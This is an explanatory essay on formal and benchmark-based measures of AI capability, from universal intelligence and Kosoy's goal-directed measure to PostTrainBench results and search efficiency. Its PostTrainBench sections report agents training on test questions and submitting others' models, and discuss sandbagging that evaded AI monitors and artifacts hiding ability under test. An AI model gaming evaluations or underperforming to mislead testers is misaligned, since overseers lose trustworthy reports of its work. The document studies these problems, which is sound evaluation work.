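A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, a universal computer that runs programs in some fixed language. If that language had a built-in command for list A, that environment would count as very simple.

The choice of machine doesn't matter much for Kolmogorov complexity. A program for one machine will run on another if you put a translator in front of it, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator. But universal intelligence uses K as an exponent, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. One bit was enough to reverse the ranking of the Table and the Sampler.

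*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how serious this problem can be. It mainly studies AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined earlier and that no computer can run. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward under the universal weights, so it has the highest possible score on the machine that defines those weights.

The proof that AIXI can fail uses an environment built around AIXI's first action, a. The environment gives zero reward forever if the agent starts with a, and the maximum reward forever if it starts with anything else. This environment is computable, so some reference machine gives it nearly all the weight, say 1 − ε, and leaves ε for all other environments. On that machine AIXI scores at most ε, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε.

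Conversely, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score within ε of the maximum.

Leike and Hutter also found that a lookup table can do well on a fair machine. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards, so only the first stretch of each environment matters much. A table that stores AIXI's action for every possible history up to some length can score as close to the maximum as you like if that length is great enough. The measure therefore can't distinguish an artifact that adapts from one that somebody filled with the right answers in advance. That may be acceptable, since both would collect the same rewards, but the table would be enormous.

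Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged reference machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but the standard would still have to be chosen. This requirement also may not exclude much, because with ε at one in a thousand, running the ordinary machine on one of the rigged machines takes at most ten extra bits.

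### Sampling environments

Universal intelligence is also uncomputable, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness replaced the infinite sum with a random sample in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Legg and Veness generate programs at random, bit by bit, and treat each one as an environment. The agent interacts with each environment for a fixed number of steps, and the AIQ is its average reward over all the programs. No separate weighting is necessary, because a random generator produces a given program of n bits with probability 2^(−n). The programs are in BF, a minimal language with eight symbols. Some programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of these, so Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 computing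 steps to respond.

They tested a random agent, an agent that tracks the average reward of each action, several versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. Most agents faced 10,000 programs. With 100,000 steps per program, the agents ranked in the expected order, with the random agent scoring zero and MC-AIXI scoring highest. MC-AIXI did worse on shorter runs, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Giving it more search at each step consistently raised its score, but letting it learn larger models helped only up to a certain size.

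Small changes to the machine, such as a different number of symbols on its tape, did not alter the ranking. Legg and Veness found this encouraging, particularly because BF was the first and only language they tried, but they accept that it is a single data point. They also suggest that the ideal reference machine would resemble the real world, so that each challenge would be as likely in the test as in life, although such a machine would be much harder to build.

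AIQ tests only one kind of generality. Legg and Veness run every program twice, the second time with all rewards negated. An artifact that ignores its rewards gains on one run what it loses on the other, so it averages zero. The Table ignores rewards, and so does the Sampler, which compares schedules by their switching times. Both would score zero, even though they perform very differently on new job lists. Of the artifacts in the scheduling example, only the Learner could score higher, and it would first need a way to collect its own data.

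Neither measure penalizes a system for the computing power it uses. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that an agent built to AIXI's specification would compute forever and never act. They propose a measure in which the environment runs the agent's code, so that a slow agent loses time in the world it is trying to influence. This is more realistic for a system that runs on servers, but their optimal agent is still defined by an uncomputable equation.

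### No Free Lunch

A useful measure of strength across many tasks has to favor some environments over others, because weighting them all equally would give every search algorithm the same score. David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorem shows that all search algorithms that never test the same option twice perform the same when averaged equally over all possible objective functions.

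A small example shows why. Suppose an artifact may test two of three schedules, and each schedule is either good or bad, which makes 2³ = 8 possible situations. Whichever two schedules the artifact tests, it finds a good one in six of the eight. Seeing the first result before choosing the second schedule doesn't help, because each untested schedule is good in half of the remaining situations. The artifact does worse only if it tests the same schedule twice, which finds a good one in four of the eight.

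In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2011) proved a similar result for a version of Legg and Hutter's measure that uses finite machines. So a general score can tell artifacts apart only if it favors some environments over others.

General scores can still be useful, because most of the situations in that equal average have no structure and nobody needs an artifact that copes with them. But the theorem does mean that a general score is incomplete without its list of environments and weights. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car with built-in knowledge of roads. It would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but you would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. For an artifact that will run on Earth, the weights should reflect the environments found on Earth.

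### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure meant to avoid choosing the environments in advance. The scorer looks for the goal that best explains an artifact's behavior, with a penalty for the goal's complexity.

A policy is a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. Every policy is the best possible one for some goal and some beliefs about the world, so being optimal in this sense doesn't show that a policy is intelligent. As with the bottle cap, you can choose the goal to fit the behavior. You can also choose beliefs in which any other behavior leads to disaster, much like the trap that Leike and Hutter set for AIXI.

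Kosoy's remedy is to compare complexities. Let U be a utility function, ζ a prior (a set of beliefs about the environment), and C a measure of complexity. Let ζ₀ be a standard prior that favors simple environments. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ for which every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

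where D is the KL divergence, which here measures how far the beliefs depart from the standard prior. For example, suppose a goal takes 200 bits to describe and the beliefs cost another 100. If the simplest policy that does as well as π takes 1,000 bits, then g is at least 1,000 − 200 − 100 = 700. In other words, achieving the goal takes 700 bits more than stating it.

A contrived goal does not give a policy a high g. A reader objected that any policy can be turned into the goal "do what this policy does", with almost no added complexity. Kosoy answered that this goal is as complex as the policy itself, so it gives a g of about zero. A policy can get a high g only from a goal that is much simpler than any policy that achieves it.

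For an artifact such as the Table, g can't exceed the artifact's own complexity, because the artifact does as well as itself. The Table's complexity is about 16 bits for the stored ordering, plus a short instruction to print it. Specifying the factory's goal takes more bits than that, because eight jobs have 8 × 7 = 56 switching times, and either the goal or the beliefs must include them. If the times follow no simple pattern, the Table's g for this goal is negative. It is simpler to describe the Table as printing a certain list than as saving time, which is close to the intuition about bottle caps.

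With U and ζ fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's bits of steering, measured over policies instead of outcomes. The default distribution gives each policy a probability proportional to 2^(−C). The total probability of all policies at least as good as π comes mostly from the simplest of them, so the negative logarithm of that total is roughly the simplest one's complexity. Kosoy's g subtracts the description lengths of the goal and the beliefs from this complexity.

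Kosoy gives two versions of C. The first is Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores computing time. It caps the score of any short program, so the Learner's g could never exceed the length of its few pages of code, however strong the models it trains. The second version also counts the time and memory used to prepare a policy, as in training, and to run it, with a weight for each resource. It counts the logarithm of time, so searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much complexity as storing n bits. If each doubling of running time adds one bit, the Sampler's 1,000 draws add about ten bits to its complexity. Because preparation counts too, a trained network can have a high g without doing any search when it chooses.

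Changing the reference machine alters the first version of g by at most a constant, as with Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can make AIXI appear unintelligent by choosing a perverse machine. This is an advantage over universal intelligence. But the constant can be larger than the difference in g between two small artifacts, and g would then not help to rank them.

Much of the rest is conjecture. Kosoy thinks it is possible to prove that intelligence is rare, meaning that a randomly chosen policy will seldom have a high g, and separately conjectures a bound on the average g of such a policy. Another conjecture is that a policy with a high enough g has nearly well-defined goals, so that two different explanations of its behavior would recommend almost equally good actions. Kosoy later wrote that the formal version of this conjecture is probably false, though a different version might work.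 The difficulty of computing g from an artifact's code was also an open problem. The definition covers all goals, all beliefs and all competing policies, so nobody can check every case for a realistic artifact.

### Scoring instrumental goals

Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, objects to scoring intelligence against any fixed goal. An AI that wants only to make paperclips would look stupid if you scored it by how many staples it produces, even if it could take over the steel industry. Universal intelligence has the same defect, because an agent that pursues something other than its reward can get a low score while being very effective.

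Taylor's alternative relies on convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any final goal. For example, a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer would both try to harness as much energy as they could, and would differ only in what they did with it. In Taylor's rough definition, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve such goals. "Tends to" allows for bad luck, since a good strategy can still fail.

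Taylor's score is attractive for judging a possibly dangerous artifact, because a builder may produce a capable artifact with a goal the builder didn't intend. A score based on the requested task would be lowest when the artifact's goal was furthest from the request. Taylor's score would still be high in that case, when a warning would be most useful.

Taylor presents the definition as provisional and describes several problems with it. It may assume that an agent has a utility function, an idea that is hard to apply to a mouse brain, for example. The score also depends on the agent's goal. A very impatient agent will neglect to gather energy because it wants results at once, and an agent that aims only to die quickly will gather none, however well it reasons. Taylor also finds it unclear whether an agent that builds more advanced agents with random goals is achieving instrumental goals.

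A commenter objected that gathering resources makes sense only over many turns, whereas intelligence should also apply to single-turn tasks. Taylor replied that the important risks come from systems that act over many turns, but conceded that question answering is less clear. The Table, the Sampler and a program that answers one question at a time have no opportunity to gather resources. The definition also doesn't give a number. To get one, somebody would have to list the instrumental goals and decide, for example, how much energy is worth a given amount of computing power, which brings back the problem of weights.

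### Separating generality from capability

An average over many tasks mixes the difficulty of the tasks an artifact can do with how evenly its successes are spread. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates these into capability and generality. Capability reflects how far up the difficulty scale an agent's successes go, and generality depends on how they are distributed along it. Any agent with limited resources must fail at some difficulty, so the paper treats generality as comprehensive performance up to a certain difficulty.

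Suppose two artifacts are tested on forty tasks, ten at each of four levels of difficulty. One solves every task at the two easier levels and none at the two harder ones. The other solves five at every level. Both solve half the tasks, but the first is more general in the sense that you can rely on it for anything up to the second level, while the second has unpredictable gaps even among the easiest tasks.

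Neither number depends on which other agents take the same test, so both are suitable for a new kind of artifact that has no similar systems to compare it with. However, somebody must rate the difficulty of each task, and a rating based on what people find hard may not suit a machine. Low generality also doesn't imply safety, because the artifact with gaps still solves five of the hardest tasks, and one of those might be the task that matters.

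### A machine-discovered learning rule

The Learner has a real counterpart. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and an update rule determines how it changes after each batch of experience. People usually design this rule. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind used an automated process to discover one.

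The rule is a neural network that starts out random. A large population of agents learns under it, each in its own environment. The process then measures how well the agents perform and adjusts the rule in a way that would have made them perform better. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the rule and use it to train new agents from scratch. An artifact score for the rule is therefore a score for the agents it trains.

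Oh and colleagues discovered a first version of their rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two unseen sets of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those sets to the discovery process to produce a second version, Disco103, and tested both versions on three other unseen games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several challenging benchmarks, including environments with very different observations and actions. Discovery on more, and more varied, environments produced stronger rules. Oh et al. found in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) that an earlier rule carried over from toy environments to Atari games.

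Outside tests on smaller tasks gave more mixed results. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, compared Disco103 with DQN, a standard human-designed algorithm. Disco103 scored 0.939 to DQN's 0.769 in a continuous ball-catching task, but 0.731 to DQN's 0.964 in a tracking task. In a third test, which reversed the agents' controls partway through, Disco103 seemed to recover much better. That lead disappeared when Luo gave both methods the same amount of stored experience to learn from, so part of Disco103's apparent strength had come from the test setup and not from the rule.

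*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used DeepMind's method to discover a new rule from sixteen artificial games, whose workings and rewards come from random neural networks. Gaspard scored the rule on a scale where random play is 0% and DQN is 100%. Agents trained with the rule scored 88% to 98% on the three groups of discovery games and averaged 95% over all sixteen. They did about as well on four unseen games from the same generator, averaging 96%.

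It did much worse on six tasks that people designed. Gaspard also ran Disco103 on these tasks, with small agents and much less training than DeepMind used. The percentages below rescale the average scores so that 0% is the score of agents trained by GREMLIN's untrained starting rule and 100% is DQN's score.

| Task | Used to discover Disco103? | GREMLIN | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | No | 65% | 96% |
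| LunarLander | No | 62% | 75% |
| Breakout | Yes | 27% | 2% |
| Space Invaders | Yes | 19% | 47% |
| Qbert | Yes | 49% | 287% |
| Seaquest | Yes | 37% | 117% |

GREMLIN averages 43% here, less than half its score on unseen games from its own generator. A system's score on unseen tasks from its builder's own source is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on unseen tasks from elsewhere.

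Disco103 averages 113% on the four games from its discovery set and 86% on the two new tasks. But its results on the familiar games range from 2% to 287%, so six tasks are too few to show that familiarity caused the difference. Those games were also only partly familiar, because Gaspard's agents read the game's memory instead of the screen. Whether Disco103 is stronger than DQN depends on the measure. Its mean over the six tasks is 104%, just ahead of DQN, but only because of Qbert. Its median is 86%, and it beats DQN on only two tasks.

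## What does a benchmark score of the artifact show, and what can it miss?

The Atari games that Gaspard and DeepMind used are a benchmark, the only kind of score most artifacts ever get. A tester runs the artifact on a fixed set of problems and counts how many it gets right, without needing a default distribution or weights for every possible environment.

### PostTrainBench

Developers usually make a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, an assistant that follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do post-training without human help.

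In each run, an agent gets one base model, one target test, one Nvidia H100 processor and ten hours. It has internet access but no starter code, training data or suggested method. It can try as many versions as it has time for, and at the end it submits one model. The four base models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, all small by current standards. There are seven tests:

- AIME 2025: competition mathematics
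- GSM8K: school arithmetic
- GPQA: graduate-level science
- HumanEval: short Python programs
- BFCL: calls to software functions
- ArenaHard-Writing: creative writing
- HealthBench-Easy: medical conversations

That makes 28 combinations, and the leading agents attempted each one three times.

The agent is the builder, and the model it submits is the artifact. The score comes from running that model, so tidy code and clever experiments don't raise it by themselves.

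To get an overall score, Rank and colleagues average each test over the four base models and then take a weighted average of the seven results. A test's weight is inversely proportional to the gap between the base models' scores and those of their official instruction-tuned versions. The gap is 83.5 percentage points on BFCL, which gets a weight of about 7%, and 27.5 points on AIME, which gets about 23%.

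In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official models and 7.5% for the base models. When Rank and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, the base models reached 18.1% without further training.

The 23.2% is an average over dozens of models, each tested only on the task it was trained for, so it doesn't measure the strength of any one artifact. Each official model, by contrast, was tested on all seven benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the overall score as a reflection of broad post-training competence, which makes it a score for the builder. The artifact scores are the separate results for each submitted model.

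### Normalized gain

A raw score mixes what the builder added with what the base model could already do. Normalized gain separates them:

g = (trained − base) / (official − base)

The gain g is 0 if the trained model scores the same as the base model and 1 if it scores the same as the official version. For Opus 4.6, g = (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 0.36.

This figure is the plain average of the seven tests' normalized gains, g, because each test's weight is c/(official − base). Multiplying a test's gain in points by its weight gives c times its g, so the overall gain is c times the sum of the seven values of g. The overall gap is 7c, and dividing the gain by the gap gives the average. For Opus 4.6, the normalized gains are 0.89 on BFCL, 0.61 on GPQA, 0.31 on GSM8K, 0.28 on HealthBench, 0.20 on HumanEval, 0.12 on AIME and 0.09 on writing. BFCL supplies more than a third of the overall gain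 even though it has the smallest weight.

The normalized gain of 0.61 on GPQA is barely more than random guessing would produce. GPQA is multiple choice, and random guessing scores 25%, while the models that Opus 4.6 trained scored 25.5%. The base models score only 8.5% because they often fail to answer in the required format, so a model that learned only to name an option at random would have a normalized gain of 0.60.

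Agents have improved quickly since March. In the conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scored 27.9%. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 39.0%, a normalized gain of 0.72, for a team of agents running on the open model GLM-5.2, compared with 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Small builders have improved too. In June, *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent model with 35 billion parameters did poorly at this work. By November, a model of that size, fine-tuned on records of earlier training runs, had beaten GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, 2026).

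Version 1.2 of the benchmark drops BFCL and keeps the other six weights in the same proportions. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives leaderboard figures from November 5, 2026 for one base model, Qwen3-4B. The best agent was Anthropic's Fable 5.1, running in the company's Claude Code software.

| Test | Weight | Base | Official | Trained by Fable 5.1 | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
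| AIME 2025 | 24.5% | 3.3 | 53.3 | 25.3 | 0.44 |
| GPQA | 24.3% | 13.4 | 44.6 | 37.5 | 0.77 |
| HealthBench | 19.9% | 13.4 | 52.7 | 53.9 | 1.03 |
| HumanEval | 11.5% | 36.6 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 1.09 |
| GSM8K | 10.1% | 41.9 | 93.8 | 91.0 | 0.95 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 9.8% | 3.4 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 1.08 |
| Overall | | 15.5 | 61.2 | 53.7 | 0.83 |

The 53.7% is not directly comparable with the 23.2% from March, because the tests and base models differ. A fairer comparison is with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. Yu and colleagues report a score of 27.1% for it on Qwen3-4B, a normalized gain of 0.26, although on the older seven tests. In well under a year, the best agents went from closing a quarter of the gap on Qwen3-4B to closing most of it. The largest remaining shortfall is in competition mathematics.

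Normalized gain has two weaknesses as an artifact score. It depends on how good the official version is, so a builder can get a high g by competing with a weak one. It also requires an official version, which a new kind of artifact, such as a Learner, won't have.

### Scores that are too high

An agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's instruction-tuned version scores 67%. The normalized gain is about 1.3. The agent trained its model only for function calls, whereas Google trained its version for conversation, reasoning, code and much else. PostTrainBench tests each model only on its target, so the agent's model could have become worse at everything else, and the score doesn't show that it is better than Google's overall. The Table's score of 15.3 bits has the same limitation, because it was measured only on the Table's own job list.

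Rank and colleagues report two more wins over official models. In one, also on BFCL, an agent's version of SmolLM3-3B scored 91% and the official version scored 84%. In the other, on GPQA, an agent's version of Gemma-3-4B scored 33% and Google's scored 31%. GPQA has 448 questions, so the lead there is about nine questions. Each GPQA score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so that result is closer to a tie.

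Contamination, meaning training on the test's questions or answers, can raise a score without making the model better at the task in general. The rules of PostTrainBench forbid both contamination and substitution, in which the agent submits a model that somebody else trained. A separate AI judge reads each run's code for signs of either, and any run it flags gets the base model's score.

In one group of newly tested agents, the judge raised 23 contamination flags against five of them. Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, received 12 flags in 84 runs. Some agents copied test questions directly, and others used public datasets that already contained them. A few studied which questions their model had failed and wrote training examples to match, which is harder to classify because ordinary training also targets a model's weak spots. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which produced the 89% on BFCL, repeatedly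 trained on that test's questions in other runs, apparently because a public copy of the test labels them as training data. The judge can miss contamination or flag it wrongly, so the 89% deserves some extra caution.

A contaminated model is weaker than its score suggests. With substitution, where the builder submits a model it didn't train, the score is accurate for the model but makes the builder look better than it should. For example, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 gave up on its own training and submitted the official Qwen3-1.7B, which had a normalized gain of 1 by definition.

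Giving flagged runs the base model's score is reasonable for ranking builders, but it discards the artifact's own score and makes the averages hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 Codex Max has a mean of 30.8% on BFCL, with a standard deviation of 50.8 points. Three runs scoring 89.5%, 1.5% and 1.5% would give those figures, and 1.5% is the base models' average score. The two low runs could have failed or been disqualified, and no model in that example scores near 30.8%. If the worry is that a builder might produce something dangerous, the best run matters more than the mean.

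A score can also be too high without anyone breaking a rule, because agents may run the target test as often as they like during the ten hours and keep the version that scores best. AIME 2025, for example, has 30 questions. Suppose an agent makes ten versions that can each solve 20% of similar problems, and their scores on these 30 vary independently. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the best of the ten will be around 31% on average. Retesting the best version on the same questions doesn't fully correct this, because part of its luck is that these particular questions happen to suit it.

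Contamination can also enter before the builder starts work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects, and it treats the original human-written fixes as the correct answers. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce some of these fixes. A judge who reads only the builder's training code would miss this, because the base model already contained the answers. The builder can also introduce contamination. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the data they used to train their own agent overlapped with HumanEval.

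### Why tests give a lower bound

If contamination and luck are excluded, success on a test proves that an artifact can do the task, while failure proves only that it didn't do the task under those conditions. The best score an artifact could reach, with the best prompt, tools and computing power, is at least as high as any observed score, but no number of tests can establish an upper bound on it.

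Elicitation alone can raise a benchmark score substantially. In the table above, the Qwen3-4B base model scores 36.6% on HumanEval. When Rank and colleagues added worked examples and removed the chat formatting, which base models handle badly, it scored 67.7%. After Fable 5.1 trained the model, it scored 81.1%. So about 70% of the improvement from 36.6% to 81.1% was possible without changing the model, although the figures come from different versions of the benchmark.

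The problem of the default distribution arises here too, because the normalized gain depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the 18.1% that the base models score with worked examples, Opus 4.6's normalized gain falls from 0.36 to 0.15, while *TrainExplorer*'s falls only from 0.72 to 0.63. Much of the March agents' gain came from bringing out abilities that the base models already had. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily in this way, by teaching base models to follow instructions and use the right format.

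Elicitation also matters for the builder. An AI agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and returns the results. Changing the scaffold, or how long the model reasons before it acts, changes what the builder can build. The table shows some of the larger effects on the overall score.

| Change | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, no training: worked examples added to the prompt | 7.5% | 18.1% | Rank and colleagues |
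| GPT-5.1 Codex Max: OpenCode scaffold replaced by Codex CLI | 7.7% | 19.7% | Rank and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3 Codex: medium reasoning effort raised to high | 13.8% | 17.8% | Rank and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash: specialized training tools added | 12.1% | 19.6% | Yu and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2: Claude Code replaced by TrainExplorer | 31.7% | 39.0% | *TrainExplorer* |
| Claude Opus 5: Claude Code replaced by Locus (version 1.2, Qwen3-4B only) | 39.9% | 50.2% | Zheng and colleagues |

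A tester who had tried GPT-5.1 Codex Max only in OpenCode would have seen 7.7%, against 7.5% for doing nothing, and might have concluded that it couldn't post-train a model. About half of the difference between Opus 5's scores in the two scaffolds comes from HumanEval, where its Claude Code run probably failed or was disqualified, because the score is exactly the base model's.

More elicitation can lower a score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% at medium reasoning effort and 17.2% at high effort, perhaps because the longer reasoning overfilled its working memory. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 tools for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records, which raised its score on Qwen3-4B from 26.7% to 32.6%. When they removed only the training tools, it scored 20.2%, which was worse than with no special tools. A tester therefore has to search for the best conditions rather than add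 everything available.

A system may also deliberately underperform when tested, which is called sandbagging. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gasteiger and colleagues at Anthropic, in which AI models could sandbag machine learning experiments without being caught by AI monitors that had no examples to learn from. A builder that did this would hand in a weaker model than it could have made. PostTrainBench can't detect sandbagging or estimate how many points it might take off a score.

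The artifact could also perform below its full ability when tested. A few lines of code could make the Sampler return a random ordering whenever a job list looked like a test. Random testing is a weak defence, because if an artifact shows its full ability on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including such an input. Rank and colleagues suggest a future version of the benchmark that would examine whether agents, when prompted to, put hidden behavior into the models they train, and whether testers can find it.

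Finally, an artifact may get more computing power after the test than during it. The Sampler gains about one bit each time its number of draws doubles, so it can do better at a million draws than its score at 1,000 shows. Builders also benefit from more time. The March agents reached only 10–12% overall in their first hour. In one AIME experiment, Claude Code made no progress in the last five of its ten hours, but *TrainExplorer*'s best score rose from 13.3% to 33.3%, a 20-point gain that a five-hour test would have missed.

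### What Rice's theorem rules out

Tests can't give an upper bound, but one might hope to get one by analyzing the artifact's code. People sometimes object that Rice's theorem makes this impossible. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

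In the scheduling example, we can call a program a strong scheduler if, for every list of eight jobs, it returns an ordering from the best 1%. No checker can always tell whether a program is a strong scheduler. If one could, then for any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P, ignores the result, and then finds the best schedule by trying all 40,320 orderings. Q is a strong scheduler if P stops, but never returns a schedule if P runs forever, so we could find out whether P stops by checking Q. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

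The theorem rules out a procedure that covers every program, always finishes and is never wrong. It leaves open a good deal:

- **Proofs about particular programs.** The formula for the Sampler's average score is one. For the Table, it is enough to read the stored ordering.
- **Procedures for a restricted class of programs.** If every program in the class stops within a known number of steps and has finitely many possible inputs, a tester could in principle try them all.
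- **Procedures that sometimes give no answer.** A cautious owner could run only those artifacts that a checker can prove to be weak, and reject the rest, including many harmless ones.

A trained language model with a fixed limit on input and output length belongs to the restricted class, so Rice's theorem does not rule out a complete check. Such a check is still impractical because there are too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The theorem becomes relevant again if the model can write and run its own programs with no limit on time or memory.

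A builder could also deliver a proof together with its artifact. Checking a formal proof is routine even when finding it was very hard. But someone would have to define "too strong" precisely enough for a proof, and a proof about schedules wouldn't cover what else the program might do on a computer with internet access. Rice's theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a universal detector of dangerous programs, but it doesn't rule out useful analysis of a particular program.

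### Capability indices and task lengths

One benchmark covers one kind of task, and its scores become less useful once the questions leak or the best systems get nearly everything right. Capability indices combine many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index places models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. GPT-5.4 scores 156.2 (uncertainty interval 153.7 to 163.8), and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scores 146.9 (144.2 to 152.6). The intervals don't overlap, so GPT-5.4 is fairly clearly the stronger model. It was also the stronger builder in PostTrainBench's March results, where it scored 20.2% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%. Claude Opus 4.1 scores 144.3 on the index, but its interval overlaps so much with Sonnet 4.5's that the index doesn't clearly show which is stronger.

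An index is less vulnerable than a single test to one leaked set of questions, and it is better evidence of generality, but its score still depends on which tests it includes. The Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* combines ten tests, including tests of scientific programming and work in a computer terminal. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose the fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. That choice makes sense for an investor. Someone worried about harm would include cybersecurity and biology, as *GDPx* does, but would have no reason to weight them by revenue.

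An artifact's benchmark score is informative only if the test's difficulty roughly matches the artifact's ability. The best model scores just 12% on *GDPx*, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress among the strongest models. But the test would probably be useless for the small models in PostTrainBench, since nearly all of them would score close to zero.

The evaluation organization METR measures task length in a unit that doesn't depend on the test, the time a skilled person would need. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. METR's 2025 study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that this horizon had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a system that starts with one-hour tasks needs about 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years, to reach tasks that take a person a working month of 167 hours. This agrees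 with Rank and colleagues, who used the same study to estimate that systems would reach month-long software tasks within five years.

Time horizons are easier to interpret than index points, and they can keep rising after a percentage score reaches its maximum, if testers can find longer tasks. But they only make sense for a broad set of tasks. For example, if a person needs a minute to work out the time lost in one ordering of the jobs, the Sampler's 1,000 draws amount to about 17 hours of human work. Checking all 40,320 orderings would take 672 hours, so on its own job list the Table delivers the result of four weeks of nonstop human work.

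## How can search power be measured, even when the search is hidden?

METR's time horizons measure tasks by how long they take a person. A tester can also measure the search power of the system itself, meaning how well it finds good options and how much extra computing power helps. The tester can count the options the system examines, measure how much its results improve with each doubling of computing power, or compare the computing power it needs with what random search needs.

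Counting the options a system looks at is the easiest of these measures and the least useful, because it measures effort. If one program finds a good schedule after looking at 40 orderings and another needs 4,000 to find the same one, the second program gets the higher count even though it is worse at searching.

Improvement per doubling is more informative. The Sampler, whose draws are independent, gains about one bit each time the number of draws doubles. A program that keeps gaining two bits per doubling must be searching better than blind sampling does. But the rate doesn't show where a program started, and it falls as the program approaches the best possible result.

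### Cost saved against random search

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define a score called search efficiency, which they use to compare organisms as different as amoebas and flatworms:

K = log₁₀ (expected cost of a random search / expected cost of the agent's search)

The resource measured can be time, energy or anything else that both searches use up. K is 0 for a system that does no better than chance, and each extra point means the system needs a tenth as much of that resource.

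The same program can have a different K for each target. Suppose a builder delivers another scheduling program, the Swapper, which starts from a random ordering of the eight jobs, swaps two jobs at a time and keeps the swaps that save time. If the customer wants any ordering from the best 1%, random draws take about 100 attempts on average. If the Swapper takes 20, then K = log₁₀ (100/20) = 0.70. If the customer wants the single best ordering, random draws take 40,320 attempts on average. The Swapper might need 400, restarting whenever it gets stuck, which gives a K of 2.0.

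K measures how efficiently an artifact achieves the result that bits of steering measure. The Sampler has a K of 0 for every target because it is a random search, and its 10.8 bits of steering all come from the 1,000 draws it makes.

Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that the random search has to follow the same rules as the agent. If it could also propose sequences that repeat a job, it would have 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, sequences to draw from instead of 40,320. K would rise by 2.6 for both targets without any change to the Swapper.

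Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that K adds up over the independent stages of a search. This is only true if the cost ratios multiply. If the Swapper schedules two lists one after the other, random search takes 200 attempts in total and the Swapper takes 40, so K is still 0.70.

One of Chis-Ciure and Levin's biological estimates is for *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food about ten cell lengths away, or 100 micrometres. From measurements of how these cells wander without a trail, they calculate that a random walk to the food would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that the real journey takes about 100 seconds, which makes the amoeba 150 to 200 times as efficient as chance and puts K between 2.18 and 2.30. Another standard formula for random walks halves the random time and lowers K by 0.3. The 100 seconds also looks optimistic, because it implies a speed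 of 60 micrometres a minute and these cells usually crawl at about 10. Using the slower speed would lower K to about 1.5. The amoeba still does far better than chance, but the accuracy of K depends on both time estimates.

### Search that happens in advance

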